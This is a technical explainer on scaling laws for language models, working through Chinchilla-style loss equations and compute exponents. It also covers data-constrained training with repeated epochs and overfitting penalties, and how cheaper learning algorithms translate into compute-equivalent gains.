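When parameters and tokens grow together, a single exponent relates the reducible loss to compute. One way to derive this exponent is to calculate the factor by which compute must grow to halve the reducible loss.

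Halving the parameter term requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α), which is 7.3. Halving the data term requires multiplying D by 2^(1/β), which is 6.7. Doing both halves the whole reducible loss, and since compute is proportional to N times D, it multiplies compute by

2^(1/α) × 2^(1/β) = 2^(1/α + 1/β) ≈ 49.

If the reducible loss falls as C^−γ, halving it multiplies compute by 2^(1/γ). The two expressions must be equal, so 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, which rearranges to

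γ = αβ/(α + β) = (0.3478 × 0.3658)/(0.3478 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.178.

The argument works for any factor, not only halving. Pearce and Song derive the same formula from the equations for the best split, and give 0.178 for the corrected coefficients and 0.155 for the original ones. These values are about half of α or β because the extra compute is divided between increasing model size and increasing training data.

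With ten times the compute, keeping the two terms in exact proportion means multiplying parameters by 3.26 and tokens by 3.07, rather than both by 3.16. In the main example, this changes the gain by about 0.00002 nats, so scaling both equally is good enough.

An exponent of 0.178 means that ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by 10^0.178, or about 1.5. Starting from the example, three such steps give:

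| Compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Gain from the last step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 10× | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The gain depends on both the exponent and how much reducible loss there is to begin with. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed the exponent at 1/6, or 0.167, and fitted the rest of the curve to seven compute-optimal points from the Chinchilla runs. The fit was very close, with a floor of 1.76 instead of 1.82. The lower floor leaves more loss to remove, so even with a lower exponent, ten times Chinchilla's compute would reduce the loss by about 0.060 nats instead of 0.053.

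### Percentages of total and reducible loss

The percentage gain depends heavily on whether it is measured against the total loss or the reducible loss. In the example, ten times the compute with balanced growth lowers the total loss by 2.7% and the reducible loss by 34%. For parameter-only growth, the figures are 2.3% and 29%. A hundredfold balanced increase lowers the total loss by 4.4% and the reducible loss by 56%.

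Both percentages are correct. A percentage of the total loss makes any gain look small, because the total includes a floor, E, of 1.8172 nats that no amount of scale can remove. A percentage of the reducible loss excludes this floor but depends on the fit's estimate of it. The gain in nats avoids both problems, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels E.

Comparing percentages across fits is therefore risky. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, on a public collection of text called the Pile. Their curve has a floor of only 0.51 nats and an exponent of 0.074, so ten times the compute removes just 16% of the reducible loss. Yet starting from their largest model, that 16% is about 0.17 nats, three times the gain in the main example. (The text is different and the starting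 compute is much lower, so a larger gain is no surprise.)

Mixing up the exponents is a worse mistake. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published scaling laws and found that nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05 for the total loss. With that exponent, ten times the compute would lower the loss in the example from 1.974 to 1.759, which is below the fitted floor. Applying 0.178 to the total loss would give 1.31, which is even further off.

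Exponents fitted without a floor describe a limited range of smaller models, for which the reducible part is a large share of the total loss. Pearce and Song fitted their artificial training curves for small models without a floor and got an exponent of 0.069, fairly close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. In the main example, the floor makes up 92% of the loss, so the total falls with an exponent of only about 0.012 over the next factor of ten.

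A gain can be worth having even if it is a small percentage of the total loss. A gain of 0.05 nats raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%, which users would hardly notice in any one word. But the same equation predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU. The real gap in loss was probably larger, because Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and the equation tends to underestimate the loss of such models.

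### Other starting points

To redo the calculation for another model:

1. Calculate the parameter term P = 482.01/N^0.3478 and the data term Q = 2085.43/D^0.3658 for the current model.
2. Decide on the growth factors, n for parameters and d for tokens. Compute grows by n × d.
3. The gain in nats is P × (1 − n^−0.3478) + Q × (1 − d^−0.3658).
4. The most that parameters alone can gain is P, and the most that tokens alone can gain is Q.
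5. To convert the gain into balanced compute, divide the reducible loss before (P + Q) by the reducible loss after, and raise the result to the power 5.61, which is 1/0.178.

For ten times the parameters in the main example, step 5 gives (0.1567/0.1118)^5.61 ≈ 6.65, the same result as the longer calculation. The shortcut is reliable only when the starting model has close to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A reader using a different Chinchilla-type fit should replace all the coefficients and exponents together, including the 5.61.

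A modest error in N changes the estimate little. Overstating N by 10% makes the parameter term about 3% too small, which is less than 0.003 nats in the example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tests the Chinchilla fit by distorting its parameter counts in four ways. The main results held under sizeable distortions, but adding a constant to every count, or an error that varied systematically with model size, could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute.

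The starting ratio of tokens to parameters matters far more. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has 200 tokens per parameter. Its parameter term is 0.182 and its data term is still 0.0752, so it is limited more by its parameters than by its data. Multiplying the parameters by ten gives the 70-billion-parameter model of the main example and lowers the loss by 0.100 nats. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by √10 would lower it by only 0.086. Adding parameters alone is better here because it brings the model to the best split between parameters and tokens for its new compute budget.

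A small increase in compute is better used on parameters if 0.3478 × P is larger than 0.3658 × Q, and on tokens if it is smaller. Many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. For these models, adding parameters initially helps more than the main example suggests.

Measurements agree with this. Dey and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens of the Pile, so only the number of parameters varied. From 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the test loss fell by 0.263 nats, from 1.845 to 1.582, for about 11 times the compute. The curve that Dey and colleagues fitted to their own balanced models falls by 0.206 nats for the same increase in compute. Pythia gained more because its 1-billion-parameter model, with about 300 tokens per parameter, was well above the curve, while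 its 12-billion-parameter model, with 25, was only 0.3% above it. The comparison is not exact because the two families differ in vocabulary and some design details, although Dey and colleagues corrected the losses for vocabulary.

Neither family included models with far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who starts from a balanced model and adds only parameters ends up in that range, where the calculated gain from parameters alone falls behind.

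## When the training data cannot grow

Balanced growth requires new text, which in the main example means 3 trillion more tokens for ten times the compute. A developer who cannot get them has to use the extra compute to add parameters, to train for more epochs (full passes over the same 1.4 trillion tokens), or to do both.

### The supply of text

Compute is growing much faster than text. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used to train language models quadruples. Growing model size and training data in equal proportion would therefore require twice as many tokens each year, but at 3% a year web text takes about 23 years to double. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the same mismatch and predicts the worst shortages in code, mathematics, medicine and languages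 other than English.

Forecasts of when text will run out depend on which text counts. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) still calls raw text abundant, but describes a shortage of text that passes strict quality filters. The relevant supply for an estimate is therefore the number of different tokens a developer is willing to train on after filtering, written U below.

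### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction of what a token can still teach it on each pass, so every repetition is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

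D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)).

Here r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Substituting D′ for D in the Chinchilla equation gives the predicted loss. With this R*, each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one, and the effective data can never exceed 16.4 times the unique text.

The table applies this formula to the main example, with the model kept at 70 billion parameters. The results are rough because they combine the refitted Chinchilla coefficients with a constant from a different set of runs.

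| Epochs | Effective tokens | Gain from repeated text (nats) | Gain from as much fresh text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 trillion | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 14.8 trillion | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| No limit | 22.9 trillion | 0.048 | 0.075 |

Measurements support the figure for four epochs. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher than with 178 billion fresh tokens. They estimated that the returns from repeating the data diminish sharply at about 16 epochs.

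Newer measurements put a lower value on repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on both fresh and repeated text, then worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. In the second epoch, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the models processed up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Their training recipe had no protection against memorising the text, which may explain part of the difference from earlier results.

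Even so, using extra compute for both more parameters and a few more passes seems better than using it all for parameters. Ten times the compute could train a 221-billion-parameter model for 3.2 passes over the 1.4 trillion tokens, or a 700-billion-parameter model for one pass. The effective-data formula predicts a gain of 0.052 nats for the first and 0.045 for the second. The gains would be equal if a repeated token were worth about half a fresh one, and in both sets of measurements it is worth more than that after 3.2 passes.

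The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong found that training on one portion of the text many times in a row before moving to the next could raise the loss by well over a nat per token, compared with going through the whole text each time. Repetition also became harmful after fewer epochs for code than for prose.

### Too many passes and too many parameters

A model overfits when it lowers its training loss by memorising particular passages, which doesn't help it on new text. Overfitting gets worse with more passes over the data, which give the model more chances to memorise, and with more parameters, which give it more room to do so. Past some point, the loss on new text rises.

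The effective-data formula cannot represent this rise, because extra passes can only increase D′. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs that showed it from their fit. Chai and Xiong could compare some multi-epoch runs with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single epoch.

Lovelace and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the Chinchilla equation:

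L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × r × N/U.

D now counts every token processed, including repeats. The penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes and to the number of parameters per unique token, and the coefficient P measures how badly a given training recipe overfits. In a version with more coefficients, the penalty grew faster than linearly with the number of extra passes.

They tested this fuller version by training the models that three equations recommended for the same text and compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

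| Equation | Parameters | Epochs | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

With half the compute, the Chinchilla recommendation was 390 million parameters and 8 epochs, and that model's loss was 2.94. Doubling the compute and following the Chinchilla equation made the model worse. The penalty equation also gave the best model in the other two settings tested, though at half the compute its lead over Chinchilla was only about 0.025 nats. These results go against Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to add epochs slightly faster than parameters.

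A number of epochs that suits a small model can be too many for a large one. Chai and Xiong trained models on a billion unique tokens and found that loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique web text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed close to 4.

No one has measured the penalty at the size of the main example. Chai and Xiong fit a similar formula, and extending it to the 221-billion-parameter model gives a penalty of about 0.02 nats for the 3.2 passes. That would make the parameter-only option look better after all. But the formula gives roughly three times the penalty that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for their 8.7-billion-parameter model, so it probably overstates the penalty for large models.

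### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorising. The usual kind for language models is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Training repeatedly strengthens the parameters that encode patterns found throughout the text, so weight decay tends to remove mainly what the model learned from a single passage.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get if text is limited and compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a 300-million-parameter model overfitted when they trained it for too many epochs. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss with this recipe was about 3.75 nats.

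They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times standard practice. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions. The largest model had 7 parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

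The 3.43 nats is the estimated lowest loss that a single model of any size could reach on this text with this recipe. More text would lower this limit, so it isn't the irreducible loss E. An exponent of 1.02 means that doubling the parameters halves the distance to 3.43. The loss therefore approaches its limit much faster than the Chinchilla exponent implies, but the gains also run out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the fit predicts that any further increase in size would lower the loss by at most about 0.04 nats. The fit estimates three coefficients from only four model sizes, but repeating the runs with other random seeds changed the limit by at most 0.02 nats.

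Combining models lowered the limit further. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different data order. Three 300-million-parameter models combined this way achieved a loss below 3.43 nats, the limit for a single model of any size. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of this size gives a limit of 3.34 nats, and extrapolating to infinitely large models as well gives 3.17.

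Kim and colleagues express these improvements as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Best trained model or ensemble | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned regularisation | 2.09× (1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29× |
| Ensemble, tuned regularisation | 3.75× (five models of 1.4 billion) | 5.17× |

The first column is safer to rely on, because the second describes models nobody can build. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since five models of 1.4 billion parameters each need as much compute per token as one model of 7 billion.

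Other work confirms that regularisation helps, though the size of the benefit varies widely. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their overfitting coefficient by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* estimates that training a model to predict the next token with random parts of the input hidden helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

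It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Kim and colleagues found similar gains in data efficiency with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the main example has 1.4 trillion, almost 900 times as many. Its ratio of parameters to tokens is less of a concern. With 700 billion parameters, it has half a parameter per token, far below the 7 at which tuned weight decay still prevented overfitting.

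### An equation with a best model size

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose an equation for both fresh and repeated data:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/U^δ.

T is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. The three parts of h stand for too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The equation reduces to Chinchilla's when h is small, overfitting is negligible, and every token is new. L is the lowest loss on new text reached during training, so the equation applies to a developer who stops training before the loss on new text starts to rise.

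Bryant and Liu trained networks on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, simulating fluid flow and predicting text in simple stories. They also refitted the equation to five published sets of language-model runs. From each of the nine sets they held back the runs with the most compute, and in a second test those with the most data. Their equation had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. For the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, the only published set of the five with repeated text, the errors were about:

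| Equation | Runs with the most compute | Runs with the most data |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Bryant and Liu | 6.0% | 4.6% |

This is a clear improvement, but errors of this size are still larger than the gains in the main example.

The biggest difference from Chinchilla is that a fixed amount of text has a best model size. Beyond that size, the overfitting term grows faster than the parameter term shrinks, so the loss rises no matter how long training lasts. With unlimited compute, the constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to the repeated-text runs give a best size of about 700 million parameters for 1 billion unique tokens and 3.7 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens. Those models are 14 and 7 times as large as the usual 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. A developer with compute to spare should therefore build a larger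 model than the Chinchilla ratio implies, up to the best size.

With the same constants, the best model size for 1.4 trillion tokens is about 130 billion parameters. Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters would raise the loss by about 0.07 nats, whereas the Chinchilla equation predicts a fall of 0.045 nats. The 700-billion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than the largest model in the fit, and several of the constants are poorly determined, so the result is a reason to check for overfitting but is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

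The rise itself is also open to doubt, because the equation is built so that an infinitely large model trained on finite text does no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues saw no rise once they tuned weight decay. Bryant and Liu acknowledge that their constants depend on the training recipe, including its regularisation, so constants from weakly regularised runs will underestimate how well large models can do.

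### Code and synthetic text

Code can replace some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's 84 billion training tokens with Python code and saw no decline on 19 language tasks. They suggest doubling the data with code and then training on the combined data for four epochs, which gives eight times the original number of tokens with little expected loss of quality.

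Synthetic text, generated by another model, is harder to count. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36 nats, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained only on the original text. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text instead, the new model still did better than the one that generated it.

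The models that wrote this text had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so the text contained no new facts. The gain came from learning more from the original text. Other researchers have found that models trained on generated text deteriorate, which they call model collapse. Kim and colleagues say that including the original text in their mixture prevented this. A developer should therefore not simply add generated tokens to U, but can measure their benefit as a gain in data efficiency, by finding how much more real text would give the same loss. Text from a stronger model trained on other data could add more, because it may contain information that the developer's own text lacks.

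### Deciding whether data or compute is the limit

Start with the number of tokens that a compute-optimal model would need. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D², so

D = √(C/0.3).

Dividing D by U, the number of unique tokens available after filtering, gives the number of epochs that balanced growth would take.

| Epochs needed | Main limit | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | Compute | Chinchilla |
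| More than 1, up to about 4 | Compute, with a small cost for repetition | Chinchilla, with D′ in place of D |
| More than about 4 | Data | An equation with an overfitting term |

The four-epoch boundary is a rule of thumb based on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the main example, using ten times the compute means training for 3.2 epochs, so the effective-data formula is a reasonable choice. At a hundred times the compute, training takes ten epochs and data become the limiting factor.

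To use an equation with an overfitting term, the developer needs to estimate its coefficients from their own training runs. The runs should cover several model sizes, amounts of unique text and numbers of epochs, because single-pass runs provide little information about overfitting. The developer should tune weight decay for each model size before fitting the equation. Otherwise, the fit may attribute a rise in loss to model size when stronger regularisation would have prevented it.

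## Converting a cheaper learning algorithm into a larger model

A more efficient learning algorithm gives a developer extra compute without extra machines. An algorithm can be more efficient in four ways, but only some of these savings allow a larger model. The table shows what each saving allows on the same machines in the same time, assuming the new algorithm learns as well as backpropagation.

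| What the algorithm saves | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Operations: c per parameter per token instead of 6 | Increase N × D by a factor of 6/c |
| Tokens: the same loss from 1/s as many | Train a model s times as large on 1/s of the tokens |
| Idle time: utilisation rises from u to u′ | Increase N × D by a factor of u′/u |
| Memory | Fit a larger model, but with N × D unchanged |

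### Fewer operations

With compute fixed, the new model size N′ and token count D′ must satisfy cN′D′ = 6ND. Rearranging gives the factor by which parameters times tokens can grow:

k = N′D′/(ND) = 6/c.

This factor works like an increase in compute, so the earlier calculation gives the gain, with k in place of the compute multiplier.

In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) counted these operations for direct feedback alignment, a method that sends the output error straight to every layer through a fixed random matrix. Because the method doesn't pass the error back from layer to layer, it needs only 4 of the 6 operations, so k = 6/4 = 1.5. Even an algorithm that learned from a single forward pass alone would need 2 operations, giving k = 6/2 = 3.

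In the main example, with losses in nats, these factors give:

| Cost per parameter per token | k | Parameters only | Gain | Balanced growth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 105 billion | 0.011 | 86 billion, 1.7 trillion tokens | 0.011 |
| 2 | 3 | 210 billion | 0.026 | 121 billion, 2.4 trillion tokens | 0.028 |

So a perfect replacement for backpropagation, with no backward computation, would lower the loss by less than 0.03 nats, about half the gain from ten times the compute. Getting below 2 operations requires a forward pass that takes less compute. Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic provide this by changing the model itself.

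The compute count must be for the version of the algorithm that works. Filipovich and colleagues got better results when they used direct feedback alignment only between blocks of layers and ordinary backpropagation inside each block. Using backpropagation inside the blocks restores some of the computation that direct feedback alignment was supposed to remove. They left this extra computation out of their count, deliberately favouring the new method.

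It is also easy to miscount the compute of algorithms that need several passes. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) fine-tuned models using only forward passes. The method shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. Each comparison takes two forward passes, or 4 operations per parameter per token. In one experiment, each step used 160 comparisons, or 640 operations per parameter per token, which is over 100 times as many as backpropagation uses. But the run needed only 80 steps, so a fair comparison has to count operations over the whole run.

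### Fewer tokens

Some algorithms learn more from each token than others. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) accounts for this by replacing D, the number of training tokens, in the Chinchilla equation with effective data, which is the number of tokens the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. If a new method needs half as many tokens as the old one, its effective data is 2D.

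The developer in the main example could then keep the same model and text and lower the loss by 0.017 nats. Training a 140-billion-parameter model on 700 billion tokens would use the same compute and lower the loss by almost exactly as much. A saving in tokens therefore helps about as much as an equal saving in operations when text is plentiful. It helps more when text is scarce, because it shrinks the data term without requiring new text.

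The useful measure of a learning algorithm is the total compute it needs to reach a given loss. The number of steps can mislead because it leaves out batch size. A method that takes half as many steps with batches twice as large processes the same amount of text and performs the same number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, stochastic gradient descent, a simple update method, needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both methods use backpropagation and need almost the same compute per token, so AdamW needed less in total because its updates were better.

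### Less idle time

Developers pay for hardware by the hour, and processors spend part of that time waiting for data or for each other. Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that training achieves. Filipovich and colleagues put it at about 50% for the best large training runs in 2022, so removing every delay could at most double the amount of training per hour.

Savings from fewer operations and less idle time multiply. For direct feedback alignment, a 1.5-fold saving in operations and a 2-fold saving from less idle time give a 3-fold saving overall, the same as for a method that needs only a forward pass and leaves utilisation unchanged. Filipovich and colleagues used this as their most favourable case, but considered it unrealistic for direct feedback alignment to remove every bottleneck.

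A new algorithm can also lower utilisation. If it cuts the number of operations needed from 6 to 4, but utilisation drops from 50% to 33%, the developer gains nothing. Backpropagation has an advantage here because engineers have spent years making it run quickly. Software can have a large effect on speed. In *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), switching off a feature that loads the next layer's parameters while the processor works on the current layer reduced speed by 31%, with the arithmetic unchanged.

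### Less memory

During training, the machines have to hold much more than the model's parameters:

- the weights, which make up nearly all the parameters;
- the gradients, one number per parameter, which show how the loss would respond to a change in that parameter;
- the optimiser state, such as Adam's running averages of each gradient and of its square;
- the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which backpropagation needs later.

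*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counted 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. It applies to Adam with mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. *Mixture of Training* (2026) gets the same total for 32-bit numbers throughout, and Yuan and colleagues count 12 bytes because they leave out the extra copy. *BitSparse* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 4 bytes, which assumes the Muon optimiser, which keeps one running average instead of two, and software that applies each gradient immediately and then discards it.

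| Set-up | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Total bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision, Adam | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| 32-bit throughout, AdamW | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Mixed precision, Adam, no 32-bit copy | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 840 GB |
| 16-bit throughout, Muon | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 280 GB |

The memory that activations take depends on the batch size and context length as well as on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with batches of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take 60 GB and everything else takes 24 GB. Developers can discard most activations and recompute them when needed. In this example, that cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires 33% more compute, because recomputing the activations amounts to a second forward pass.

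An algorithm without a backward pass needs no gradients, optimiser state or stored activations. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Chaubard and colleagues estimate that this reduces memory from about 600 GB to 60 GB. Suppose a similar tenfold saving let the developer in the main example fit 700 billion parameters where only 70 billion fitted before. If each parameter still takes 6 operations per token, the same compute now covers only 140 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. The equation gives:

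| | 70 billion parameters | 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 140 billion |
| Parameter term | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Data term | 0.0752 | 0.1746 |
| Loss | 1.974 | 2.028 |

The larger model fits, but its predicted loss is 0.054 nats higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the equation underestimates loss at 0.2 tokens per parameter.

Systems that save memory without changing the learning algorithm face the same limit. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to divide the weights, gradients and optimiser state of a trillion-parameter model among 1,024 processors, with 16 GB on each, but warned that training it could take more than a year. Yuan and colleagues trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on a single processor by keeping most of the data in the host computer's main memory. Their system sustained about 250 trillion operations per second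 on a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, Chinchilla's training run would take about 75 years. They designed the system for fine-tuning, which needs far less compute.

When training from scratch, memory is often not the constraint, even on one processor. At 250 trillion operations per second, a month of training provides about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for that budget has about 2.3 billion parameters and needs 37 GB of memory, not counting activations. Yuan and colleagues measured this speed on a processor with 96 GB.

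Saving memory does help indirectly. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that a developer can use the saved memory for longer contexts or larger batches as well as for a larger model, and that larger batches can raise utilisation. Saving memory can also make recomputing activations unnecessary. Recomputation raises the compute from 6 operations to 8, so avoiding it gives k = 8/6, or about 1.33. For a developer who would otherwise recompute, the limit for a single forward pass is 4 rather than 3. In each case, the improvement in loss comes from the compute or time that the saved memory frees, and the developer should count it as a gain in compute or time.

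### The compute-equivalent gain

Most cheaper algorithms learn somewhat less well than backpropagation, so a developer needs a way to weigh the saving against the loss of quality. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

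1. Train the best model the old method allows with compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the new method and the same compute.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The measure was developed for improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works equally well for learning algorithms. A gain of 2 means the new method improves the model as much as doubling the compute would. If the gain is below 1, the developer should keep the old method.

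A scaling law makes it possible to calculate the gain from two numbers. One is k, the saving in compute. The other is q, the factor by which the new method multiplies the reducible loss when both methods use the same N and D:

q = (L_new − E)/(L_old − E).

If backpropagation leaves a reducible loss R, the new method leaves qR at the same size. The developer then uses the saved compute for a larger model and more text. With balanced growth, k times the compute divides the reducible loss by k^0.178, so the result is qR/k^0.178. The new method does better than backpropagation only if this is less than R, which means

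k^0.178 > q.

For k = 3, q can be at most about 1.22, and for k = 1.5 at most about 1.07. In the main example, an algorithm that uses a third as much compute (k = 3) may raise the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model from 1.974 to at most 2.008 nats, an increase of 1.7%. For k = 1.5, the largest acceptable increase is 0.012 nats, or 0.6%. A new method can therefore come within 1% of backpropagation's total loss and still waste compute. If the developer has no more text and can only add parameters, the limit on q for k = 3 falls to 1.20.

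To turn k and q into a compute-equivalent gain, find the compute multiplier G that would let backpropagation match the new result. That requires G^0.178 = k^0.178/q, so

G = k/q^5.61.

The large power makes small losses of quality expensive. The table applies the formula to the main example.

| q | Loss at the original size | G for k = 1.5 | G for k = 3 | Change in loss after balanced growth, k = 3 |
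|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.974 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −0.028 |
| 1.05 | 1.982 | 1.14 | 2.28 | −0.021 |
| 1.10 | 1.990 | 0.88 | 1.76 | −0.015 |
| 1.20 | 2.005 | 0.54 | 1.08 | −0.002 |
| 1.30 | 2.021 | 0.34 | 0.69 | +0.011 |

A 10% increase in reducible loss cancels a 1.7-fold saving in compute. In Ho and colleagues' terms, that increase is like losing 24% of the effective parameters and 23% of the effective tokens.

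### A shifted curve or a different exponent

The break-even rule assumes that q from one scale holds at another. This is correct if the new method only shifts the curve, because the two methods' reducible losses then form parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has a different exponent, the lines converge or diverge, and the gain changes with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, and a single multiplier as its value at one budget.

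Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−γ with the old method and C^−γ′ with the new one. Each time compute grows by a factor F, the gain is multiplied by F^(γ′/γ − 1). As an invented example, take a method with k = 3 and q = 1.1, measured in training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. Its gain there is 1.76. Chinchilla's budget is 5,880 times as large, and the gain at that budget depends on the new exponent:

| Exponent of the new method | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP |
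|---|---|---|
| 0.178 (same as backpropagation) | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.170 | 1.76 | 1.19 |
| 0.160 | 1.76 | 0.73 |

With an exponent of 0.160, the two lines cross at about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The new method saves compute below that budget but wastes it above. A method can also look poor in small experiments but do better than the existing one at scale. Filipovich and colleagues list both possibilities, along with a new method that is better at every budget and one that is never better.

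Differences this small are hard to detect, and are smaller than the standard errors on α and β in the refitted Chinchilla equation. Ho and colleagues used data on more than 200 published language models to try to separate the two kinds of improvement. Equations in which algorithms act as multipliers explained about 91% of the variation in held-out data, and equations that allowed different or changing exponents typically explained 88% to 91%. It may therefore be impossible to tell from published results alone which kind of improvement a method brings.

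A method can also raise the floor by adding a fixed amount of loss that scaling can't remove. For example, a method with k = 3 might add 0.02 nats at every size. At Chinchilla's budget, it would still lower the loss overall, because the saved compute lowers the loss by 0.028 nats. At ten times that budget, less reducible loss remains, so the saved compute would lower the loss by only 0.018 nats, and the method would raise the loss overall. Once the old method's loss falls below the new method's floor, the compute-equivalent gain no longer exists, because no amount of compute lets the new method match the old one.

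### What to measure before making a forecast

Before predicting what a cheaper algorithm will gain, a developer should measure the following:

1. Operations per parameter per token over the whole run, including repeated passes, recomputed activations and any backpropagation that remains. This gives c and k.
2. Training time per token for both methods on the intended hardware, each with well-optimised software. This shows how much of k survives in practice.
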